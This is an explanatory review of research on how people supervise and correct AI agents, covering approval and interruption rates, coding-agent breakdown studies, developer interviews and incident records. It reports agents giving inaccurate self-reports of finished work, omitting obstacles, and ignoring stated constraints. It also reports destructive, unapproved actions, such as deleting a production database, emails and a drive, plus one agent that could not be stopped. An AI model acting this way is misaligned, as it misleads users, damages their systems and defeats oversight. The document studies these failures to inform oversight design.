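The best data on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used Claude Code around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

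These trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising the same work. Someone who reviews every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. If they turn the prompts off, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent. They may also have learned from experience to recognize a run that is going wrong.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a correction. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32 percent share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent mid-run in only about 3 percent of turns. The data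 also can't show how many errors they missed. People who find an agent useful are more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the trend may partly reflect who keeps using it.

Most interruptions probably also depend on the user being present. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but the longest lasted more than 45 minutes, and people who start those often intend to do something else in the meantime. On long runs, it helps if the agent stops itself when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic could not tell whether those questions came at the right moments.

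### Going back to an earlier step

When an agent goes wrong halfway through a task, interrupting it stops further damage but leaves the mistake in the conversation. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and run the task again from there. This would keep the good work before the error and remove the replies that built on the error. Neither an ordinary refinement nor a fresh start does both.

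In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe AGDebugger, a tool for developers who work with teams of agents. In these teams, one agent plans the task and sends instructions to others that browse the web or write code. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, so the user can pick an earlier message, rewrite it and restart the team from that point. The old run stays beside the new one so the user can compare them.

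One test question was how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages, totaling about 6,400 words, and got the answer wrong. The planning agent had asked the browsing agent to find the player in a table of statistics without telling it to sort the table first. A user could go back to that message, add the instruction to sort, and see whether the agents then found the right row.

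Epperson and colleagues first asked six people with experience of language models to find the errors in failed runs. These participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried a change. The researchers then gave eight other people a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. This second group rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight succeeded.

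People can value a control highly and still fail to fix the problem with it. Of the participants' 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, but some asked the browsing agent to do several things at once when it could handle only one. Participants also couldn't easily tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently on a second run even without it. The two people who succeeded had both edited messages near the start of the run. Late edits left most of the earlier conversation in place, and the agents often continued as before. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the experiments on split requests, in which models relied too heavily on their own earlier responses.

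Rewinding also can't undo what an agent has done outside its own system. AGDebugger can return a browser to an earlier page, but it can't unsend an email. Permission prompts are therefore most useful before irreversible actions.

### Should software approve routine actions?

Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The best argument for this is that human reviewers miss most dangerous commands. In the 1,053-person test, 86 percent of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 percent got past the automated reviewer. An agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands under automated review for the same number to get through. Automated review also isn't affected by fatigue after 50 prompts, and it covers people who would otherwise turn the checks off. Users can then focus on plans and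 interruptions, where they have more to contribute.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue the opposite in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To step in at the right moment, a user has to know what the agent is doing and understand the work well enough to recognize a mistake. Both take practice, and users get less of it as the agent does more unattended. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents. On this view, the 13.6 percent figure measures how badly people review many mostly harmless prompts, not how well they could review a few important ones.

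Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired user's approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents trained this way would be even harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other research and doesn't include an experiment on whether months of using agents make people worse at supervising them. The decline in Anthropic's test happened within a session, so it is evidence of fatigue rather than lost skill. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that people don't simply stop intervening, though it doesn't show that they have kept their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results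 to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen.

The two sides agree on several points. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks of anything that doesn't require human judgment, and want agents to group related actions so that people can review them together. They also suggest planting known errors to see if overseers catch them, as Anthropic did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining disagreement is about what users should do with the attention that automated review frees up. Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to use some of it to keep people capable, for example through regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks.

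For routine actions, the evidence favors automated review over the approvals most people actually give. It doesn't show that people should stop reviewing irreversible actions, especially when only they know what they meant. Anthropic's test also didn't include a promising arrangement where software handles the routine cases and the user sees only a few doubtful ones. People might review those much more carefully, or they might assume the software had already caught anything serious.

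Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and intervene in the system's operation. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so organizations need to check the current timetable. A permission prompt lets people stop an action, but Anthropic's test suggests that it does little to keep them alert enough to do so. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must do while rarely addressing whether they realistically can.

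## Usage logs: how people correct AI systems in daily work

Usage logs record what people typed and what an AI system did in response, so they show how people correct AI in work they chose themselves. However, an error leaves a mark in a log only if the user noticed it and wrote something about it. Roughly,

pushback per task = chance of an error × chance that the user notices it × chance that the user mentions it

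Complaints in a usage log can fall because the agent makes fewer errors or because users notice fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 20 of every 100 tasks, and users notice half of the errors and mention every one they notice. The log will contain ten complaints per 100 tasks. If the agent improves and makes only ten errors, the log will contain five. It will also contain five if the agent still makes 20 errors but users have come to trust it so much that they notice only a quarter of them.

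### Finding breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor in about 60 percent of the sessions and a command-line agent, usually Claude Code, in the rest. The sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent.

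Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer later corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found breakdowns in three steps, using the language model GPT-5.4:

1. The model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only beside an instruction in the third. It recorded 29,896 possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence.
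2. The model then checked whether the quotations supported each record. It rejected 46 percent of the records and kept 16,118.
3. It labeled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

The second step removed two common kinds of mistake. In some cases, the model had flagged behavior that the developer hadn't objected to. In others, it had counted an action as missing when the agent may have taken it outside the recorded chat.

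Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine. The model's labels were less reliable, matching the experts' labels 84 percent of the time for the form of a breakdown, 72 percent for its cause and 64 percent for the severity of the damage. The experts also often disagreed with each other about cause and severity.

### What developers objected to

An episode can take more than one form, so these shares add up to more than 100 percent.

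| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38% | The developer asked for a minimal database change, and the agent began a full migration |
| Misread intent | 27% | The developer asked for pages of results, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever |
| Inaccurate self-report | 23% | The agent reported that a feature was complete, and it failed on first use |
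| Faulty code | 18% | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12% | The agent blamed old files for an error in the current code |
| Overreach | 10% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape, and the agent changed the layout |
| Failed command | 3% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the system didn't accept |

Faulty code appeared in fewer than one in five episodes. Automatic tests would miss most of the more common problems, because code can work and still not be what the developer asked for.

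In 44 percent of the episodes with a misread intent, the request was underspecified. One developer who wanted separate pages of results wrote only "could we paginate?", got a scrolling page, and had to ask how to get to the next page. The scrolling page worked, but the answer was misdirected because the developer wanted something else. Asking for separate pages instead of scrolling in the first message could have prevented this.

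In most constraint violations, the developer had already stated the rule, so adding more detail to the request would not have prevented them. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required, even after repeated pushback. Restating such a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the user has to check it again after each round. Newer models may do better. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, and reports that GPT-6 Astra, released after these sessions, keeps track of them.

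Command-line users objected to violated constraints more often than editor users did (49 percent of episodes compared with 32 percent) and to faulty code much less often (8 percent compared with 23 percent). The two groups used different agents for different work, which may explain these differences. Editor users also have the code in front of them, so they may notice more of its faults.

### Inaccurate self-reports

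An agent that reports unfinished work as complete can hide a failure the user would otherwise have seen. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, the program immediately stopped with an error because the database lacked a column. Using the feature exposed a fault that the generic check had missed, because the check's only evidence was another report from the same agent.

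In 28 percent of these episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing. A user who trusts such a report has no reason to look for the file.

Estimates of how often agents misreport their own work depend heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues' figures imply almost 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organization Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues counted any claim of success that the developer later contradicted, even if the agent had made an honest mistake. Transluce presumably used a narrower definition.

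*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 launch post, reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Omissions are especially hard to study through pushback because users can't object to a problem they never learn about, whereas they can discover a false claim of success by trying the feature.

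### What happened after the pushback

Tang and colleagues could see how a breakdown was resolved in only 1,504 of 16,118 episodes (9.33 percent). Of those 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49 percent, the developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. These last three percentages are easy to misread as covering all 16,118 episodes.

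The outcome of 91 percent of the breakdowns is unknown. Some of these may have been resolved, since a developer who gets a working fix usually moves on to the next request without confirming it, and one who repairs the code by hand may not mention it. Fixes after pushback make up about 8.5 percent of all breakdowns, so the true success rate of pushback could be almost anything above that.

The figures are also weak evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because the dataset includes only breakdowns that a developer objected to. If an agent fixed its own mistake before the developer wrote anything, the developer usually didn't object, so the mistake wasn't counted.

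Most breakdowns (90.5 percent) wasted developers' time and reduced their trust but did not damage the software. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login. The agent's change to the cloud configuration replaced the user account store and destroyed its data, and its later changes would have deleted the store again. These figures would not include damage discovered after a session ended.

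Correcting an agent in one session often didn't prevent breakdowns in the next. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52 percent chance of containing one, compared with 34 percent otherwise. The same kinds of breakdown tended to recur, particularly failed commands. This suggests that a problem with the computer's setup is worth fixing at its source, since the agent will otherwise run into it again. It doesn't show that agents forgot the correction, because some projects may be harder and some developers complain more readily.

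### How often people push back

Baumann and colleagues found far more pushback than Tang and colleagues did. Claude Code users in the September 2026 version of SWE-chat pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, or 50 percent counting interruptions. That version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. Other papers still quote lower figures from the smaller April version.

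Tang and colleagues found only about five breakdowns per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. This is far below Baumann and colleagues' 46 percent because the two studies counted different things. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label each message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. A correction could supply missing information or change the approach. Tang and colleagues grouped all the messages about one problem into a single episode and counted it only if the quotations showed that the agent had departed from what the developer wanted. The 46 percent figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often people steer an agent than of how often it makes a mistake.

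People may also push back most where mistakes are easiest to see, as when a button is in the wrong place. Among the topics Baumann and colleagues identified, work on the visible part of websites and apps was one of two with the highest pushback rate, 74 percent.

#### How much of the agent's code people keep

Another measure of correction is how much of an agent's work is kept. In the September version, 59.4 percent of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project). Excluding lines that an agent later replaced itself, the figure is 65.4 percent. People deleted most of the rest before the commit.

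The first of these figures has risen from 44.3 percent in the April version. Agents may have improved, but the rise could also come from a different mix of people and tools, since the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent.

Deleted code isn't necessarily wrong, since people also delete experiments and code they no longer need. On the other hand, the logging tool uploads a session only when it leads to a commit, so the dataset leaves out sessions in which people threw everything away. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions ended this way and each counted as a complete failure, the average success rating would fall from the observed 73 out of 100 to 59.

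How much code people keep and how often they push back may not reveal its security flaws. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. People kept 65 percent of what the agent wrote in these sessions, compared with 56 percent when they shared the coding with it, and they pushed back about as often. Yet an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner can raise false alarms.

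### Repeating a request unchanged

When people retry a request, they often don't change it. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied four weeks of logs from early 2025 for Transform Code, a tool that Google's programmers use to edit selected lines. The programmer types a short instruction, looks at the proposed edit, and accepts it, discards it or tries again. Transform Code isn't an agent, but its logs are an unusually clear record of what people do after an unsatisfactory result.

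Nam and colleagues compared about 108,000 pairs of consecutive prompts that programmers had sent within ten minutes of each other for similar pieces of code. The two prompts were identical in about 22,000 pairs (20 percent). In a separate count of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7 percent repeated the previous prompt within ten minutes and within three lines of the same place. One programmer sent the same prompt 13 times. The 7 percent figure better shows how common repetition is overall, while the 20 percent figure better shows what people do when they return to the same code.

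Programmers who did change a prompt usually changed only a few characters. Nam and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the expected benefit. Using the tool's retry button takes almost no effort, and a language model can give a different answer to the same prompt. Trying once more may therefore be reasonable, but it can't supply a fact missing from the prompt.

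Nam and colleagues examined 72 requests that had led to unsatisfactory edits and found that 28 lacked a detail such as a variable's name or type. Another 28 didn't explain how to make the change, 12 left the goal unclear, 11 assumed knowledge of the wider project, and six didn't specify where the change should apply. Some requests had two of these gaps. One programmer had written only "simplify this", and the tool changed what the code did while shortening it. In five cases the researchers saw nothing wrong with the prompt, so better wording would probably not have helped.

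### Silent repairs

The Transform Code logs also recorded typing and deleting, which conversation logs leave out. They show what programmers did next in the same part of the code:

| Next action | After rejecting an edit | After accepting an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Deleted something | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Sent another request | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Pasted something | 9.2% | 5.8% |

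Programmers who rejected an AI edit were more likely to start typing than to ask again, and those who accepted one most often deleted something next. Some of this was ordinary work on the next task, but Nam and colleagues interpret much of it as refining the accepted edit. These edits would look like successes in a log that recorded only acceptances, and a log of conversations would contain no pushback. Tang and colleagues likewise warn that their data miss small coding errors that developers fixed by hand.

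### Giving up without saying so

Researchers have to ask users about failures that leave no trace in a conversation. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that students at an American university used for two weeks to submit ChatGPT conversations, along with a note on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers analyzed 194 conversations from 25 students and counted a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated one.

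Students sent at least one follow-up message in 61.5 percent of the conversations. They reported failure in 30 percent of these, compared with 12 percent of the conversations that ended after one exchange. People write more follow-ups when a task is hard or the first answer is poor, so the follow-ups themselves may not cause the failures. A follow-up is also only a weak warning sign, since students did not report failure in 70 percent of the conversations that had one.

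In the most common failure, a third of the total, the AI answered a different question from the one the student meant. A similar share of coding episodes, 27 percent, involved a misread intent, although the tasks and AI systems were very different.

Judging from the percentages, nine of the 45 failed conversations had no follow-up message, so a search for pushback would have missed them. Other students gave up later. One stopped a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting", and one went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. Another student exchanged 16 follow-up messages with no sign of a problem and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but wrote in the note that about 10 percent of the answers had been inaccurate.

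The failure rates can't be generalized to all students because the sample was small and the students chose which conversations to submit. The researchers asked for conversations worth reflecting on, which could have raised the share of failures. Silent errors are missing from this data too.

### What expertise changes

People who know a subject well get more out of each request and recover better when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at that task, regardless of job title. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catching a case it got wrong.

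| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions Claude took per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words Claude wrote per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |
| Troubled sessions that ended in at least partial success | 60% | about 80% |

A session was "troubled" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit that matched the work. Novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for every other group. Most of the benefit of expertise came from basic competence, since intermediate users reached partial success in troubled sessions about as often as experts.

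Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. This makes sense if the hard part is knowing what a correct result looks like, because users who know that can decide what to check and what to ask for next.

These results are partly circular. Claude based its ratings of expertise partly on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone who directs the agent well and catches its mistakes is therefore more likely to be rated an expert. Experts may also run tests and save their work more often, which makes their successes easier to verify. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, but this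 doesn't remove either problem.

The measure of trouble also misses errors that users don't notice. If a novice unknowingly accepts faulty code, the session may contain no visible errors or complaints and end with thanks. It wouldn't count as troubled and could even count as a success, so the true gap between novices and experts may be wider than the table suggests.

### Does less pushback mean better agents?

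In Tang and colleagues' data, the breakdown rate fell by about eight per 1,000 user messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved a great deal over that period, which probably explains part of the decline. But command-line sessions also became more common, and because they had fewer breakdowns than editor sessions (5 per 100 user messages compared with 13), that shift alone would lower the overall rate.

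Less checking would also lower it. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent by late summer. People who leave all the writing to an agent may read less of the code. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced Claude Code users also approved more actions automatically. However, SWE-chat users interrupted their agents about as often throughout the period, so they had not stopped paying attention.

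The mix of breakdowns also changed, with violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports making up a larger share, and faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach a smaller one. A category's share can grow even as its count falls. For example, if breakdowns fall from 100 to 60 and inaccurate self-reports fall from 20 to 15, their share rises from 20 to 25 percent. The evidence is stronger for violated constraints, whose share grew among both editor and command-line users. The rise in the share of inaccurate self-reports within each group was small enough to be due to chance.

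Tang and colleagues think training may explain the change. AI developers can easily reward code that passes tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent followed a user's rules or reported its work honestly. Another possible explanation is that people read less code and rely more on the agent's summary. They would then complain less about faulty code even if there were just as much of it, and their remaining complaints would be about what they still look at.

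To tell better agents from less careful users, researchers would need to give old and new agents the same work and the same user. They can't just send a new agent the messages from an old session, as Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf*, because a complaint about saving a change too early makes no sense to an agent that waited. Kim, Wu and Kim built a simulated user that infers from the recording what the developer wanted and objects only when the new agent's actions call for it. When 16 developers saw their own sessions replayed with three agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. But the simulated user bases its standards on what the original developer asked for, objected to or accepted, so it is likely to miss errors that the developer never noticed.

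## Interviews, field cases and incident records: shortcuts people use and failures they could not correct

Usage logs don't show what people looked at before they accepted a result, or why they stopped looking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Of the 17, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

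### Supervising an agent before, during and after a run

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some wrote instruction files about the project or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces, because these leave the agent fewer choices and are easier to review. It was hard to know how much detail to give. One developer imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write code for that single stop, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

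Most developers rarely watched the agent work, because the tasks they gave it in commercial software usually took a minute or less. A few noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that redirecting a confused agent didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and "restart all over again". That matches the experiments in which models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies.

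Developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They had a lot of agent code to read, and they found it harder to read than their own. Each fix gave them more to read, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. How much they read depended on what was at stake. One developer whose code fed into a larger system approved every line, while another who only needed a demonstration let the agent "run wild".

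### Four shortcuts

Few developers can read everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts developers use instead, and regard them as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The researchers didn't measure how often each shortcut fails, but the way it works shows which errors it would miss.

**Relying on the plan.** Five developers relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its output. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter. This is reasonable when the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the request, and when something else will test how it carried out the plan. But it misses errors the agent makes while carrying out the plan, such as guessing the youth ticket price in the aquarium task.

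**Several developers read the test results instead of the code.** One argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement, nobody would need to look at the code. The shortcut is reasonable to the extent that the tests do capture the requirements, so a person has to review the tests. It misses any requirement that the tests leave out, like the refunds in Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can leave the same requirement out of both. A failed test is more informative because it gives the developer a place to start reading.

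**People skim instead of reading closely.** Before submitting code, one developer looked over the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming catches problems that are visible without close reading, such as a missing file or an unconnected component, but it misses a reversed condition because the line looks normal. Skimming the agent's summary is even riskier, since the summary may describe work the agent didn't do.

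**People tend to trust the agent when the work is unfamiliar.** One developer, working with a library they had never used, said they usually had to trust the model. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Relying on the model this way is reasonable for a prototype, or when somebody who knows the subject will review the work later, but it lets through mistakes that take expertise to recognize. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but Shi and colleagues found that two models often make the same mistake.

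Interviews reveal only what people remember and are willing to admit. Dhanorkar and colleagues neither watched the developers work nor inspected their code, and a developer whose shortcut had let an error through might not know it. The division into before, during and after partly reflects the order of the interview questions. The study is good evidence that experienced developers take these shortcuts, but not of how common the shortcuts are or how much damage they do. Developers who now give agents much longer tasks may have more reason to watch the agents work.

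### A scientist and five agents at an X-ray facility

Researchers who keep every message between a person and a team of agents can trace who made each error and who caught it. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) did this for three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory that took more than 50 hours in total. The agents scanned thin films of nanoparticles with X-rays, analyzed each measurement and used it to choose the next spot to measure.

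One scientist directed the work in ordinary language. A lead agent passed tasks to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose the measurement points and drew plots. All of them used Claude Opus 4.8. Afterward, a newer Claude model went through the 4,794 messages and identified 392 corrections, meaning cases where someone showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. Adding up the three experiments gives these totals:

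| Who introduced the error | Scientist caught it | Lead agent caught it | A specialist agent caught it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Lead agent | 27 | 88 | 75 | 190 |
| Specialist agents | 26 | 66 | 53 | 145 |
| Not identified | 2 | 8 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 57 | 176 | 159 | 392 |

The lead agent introduced about half of the errors and caught nearly half of its own. The scientist sent about 17 percent of the messages and caught 15 percent of all errors. The scientist made only one of the recorded fixes, mostly pointing out problems for the agents to repair.

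The agents and the scientist tended to catch different problems. In the third experiment, the agents had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had no effect, which could not have been discovered by rereading it, and a specialist agent corrected the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements were drifting toward the wrong kind of structure, and that the analysis had assigned orientations to spots where the data had no valid peak.

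A program can run without errors and log believable numbers while measuring the wrong thing. Someone who knows the experiment's purpose and what the sample can physically look like can recognize that the result is implausible, especially in a picture. But the agents could search code, logs and files quickly. They corrected the scientist about a wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten, and a mistaken belief that the team hadn't collected any data yet. When the scientist questioned an odd orientation value, the lead agent traced it to the wrong image frame.

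This explanation fits the examples, but Luthra and colleagues didn't count how many of the scientist's 57 catches were of this kind. They studied one scientist at one instrument. In each experiment, 32 to 41 percent of the corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no change to the code or settings. Two models from another company reviewed who had introduced, caught and fixed each error, and fully agreed in 84 and 79 percent of cases. The totals leave out errors that nobody caught, so they don't measure what share of errors the team missed.

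### 695 incidents

The scientist and the agents could usually fix the errors they found, but incident databases collect cases that ended badly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag and words in the titles, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They read the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no agent, caused no actual harm, or involved a failure that didn't arise between an agent and the people around it.

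Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 of the remaining 695 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 types of failure. They also coded a system's autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of its actions, and high if the system took the lead. To test the categories, both researchers coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement on the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

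Four of the types concern what happens once something has gone wrong. An incident can belong to more than one.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the system or hand over to a person, and fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
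| Nobody can undo or properly remedy the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. The agents in the high-autonomy incidents are the most similar to the browser and coding agents in the experiments.

#### An error that nobody noticed in time

The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department. It contained academic references and a quotation from a court judgment that a tool based on GPT-4o had invented. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. "Undetected" here means undetected at the time, because a database can't include errors that nobody ever discovered.

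#### No time to intervene

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be doing a routine task. It used an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the deletion took a single command and nine seconds, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. No one could have read and understood the command in time to stop it.

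Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Wang and colleagues don't mention the recovery and cite the deleted backups as an example of why reversal can be impossible. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss". An incident record may describe only what people knew in the first few days.

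#### A failed attempt to stop

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and had to run to the computer where the agent was operating. The failure was visible and Yue's messages used the right words, but they didn't stop the agent.

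Yue blamed the size of the inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a long session can reach the limit on how much text a model can work with, so the software compresses the earlier conversation to make room. The instruction to confirm seems to have been lost in that compression.

The size of the loss is less well established than the failed stop, because accounts of it differ. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. The heading of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete them.

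#### No way to repair the harm

Wang and colleagues report that a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's temporary files, and it ran a command that deleted everything on a drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. The user knew what had gone wrong and what the agent should have done, but further requests could not undo the deletion.

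### What incident counts can show

These cases confirm that each type of failure happens and show which controls were missing. They can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. News coverage favors dramatic harm, well-known products and stories in English, but lasting damage was very rare in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

The search also missed relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230 overall. All 23 fit the existing types, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

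In the table, 54 of the 60 incidents that left no time to intervene were at high autonomy. Autonomy is plausibly a cause, because an agent that acts without waiting for its user leaves less time to react. But the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent and involve different products, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences in the counts.

Their main argument is that how a company sets up an agent determines what users can see, stop and undo, whichever model the agent runs on. The PocketOS case supports this, since the same command would have done little lasting harm if deletion had been delayed. Testing the argument more generally would require comparing the same model on the same task under different setups, and incident records don't contain such comparisons. Neither database records how many steps the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could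 undo the result.

### Why an action is harder to correct than an answer

If an agent gives the wrong price for an aquarium pass, the user can ignore the answer and refine the request, because the error hasn't affected anything outside the conversation. Once the agent has bought the passes, refining the request won't undo the purchase. The user then needs a second action, such as a refund, which the aquarium has to allow.

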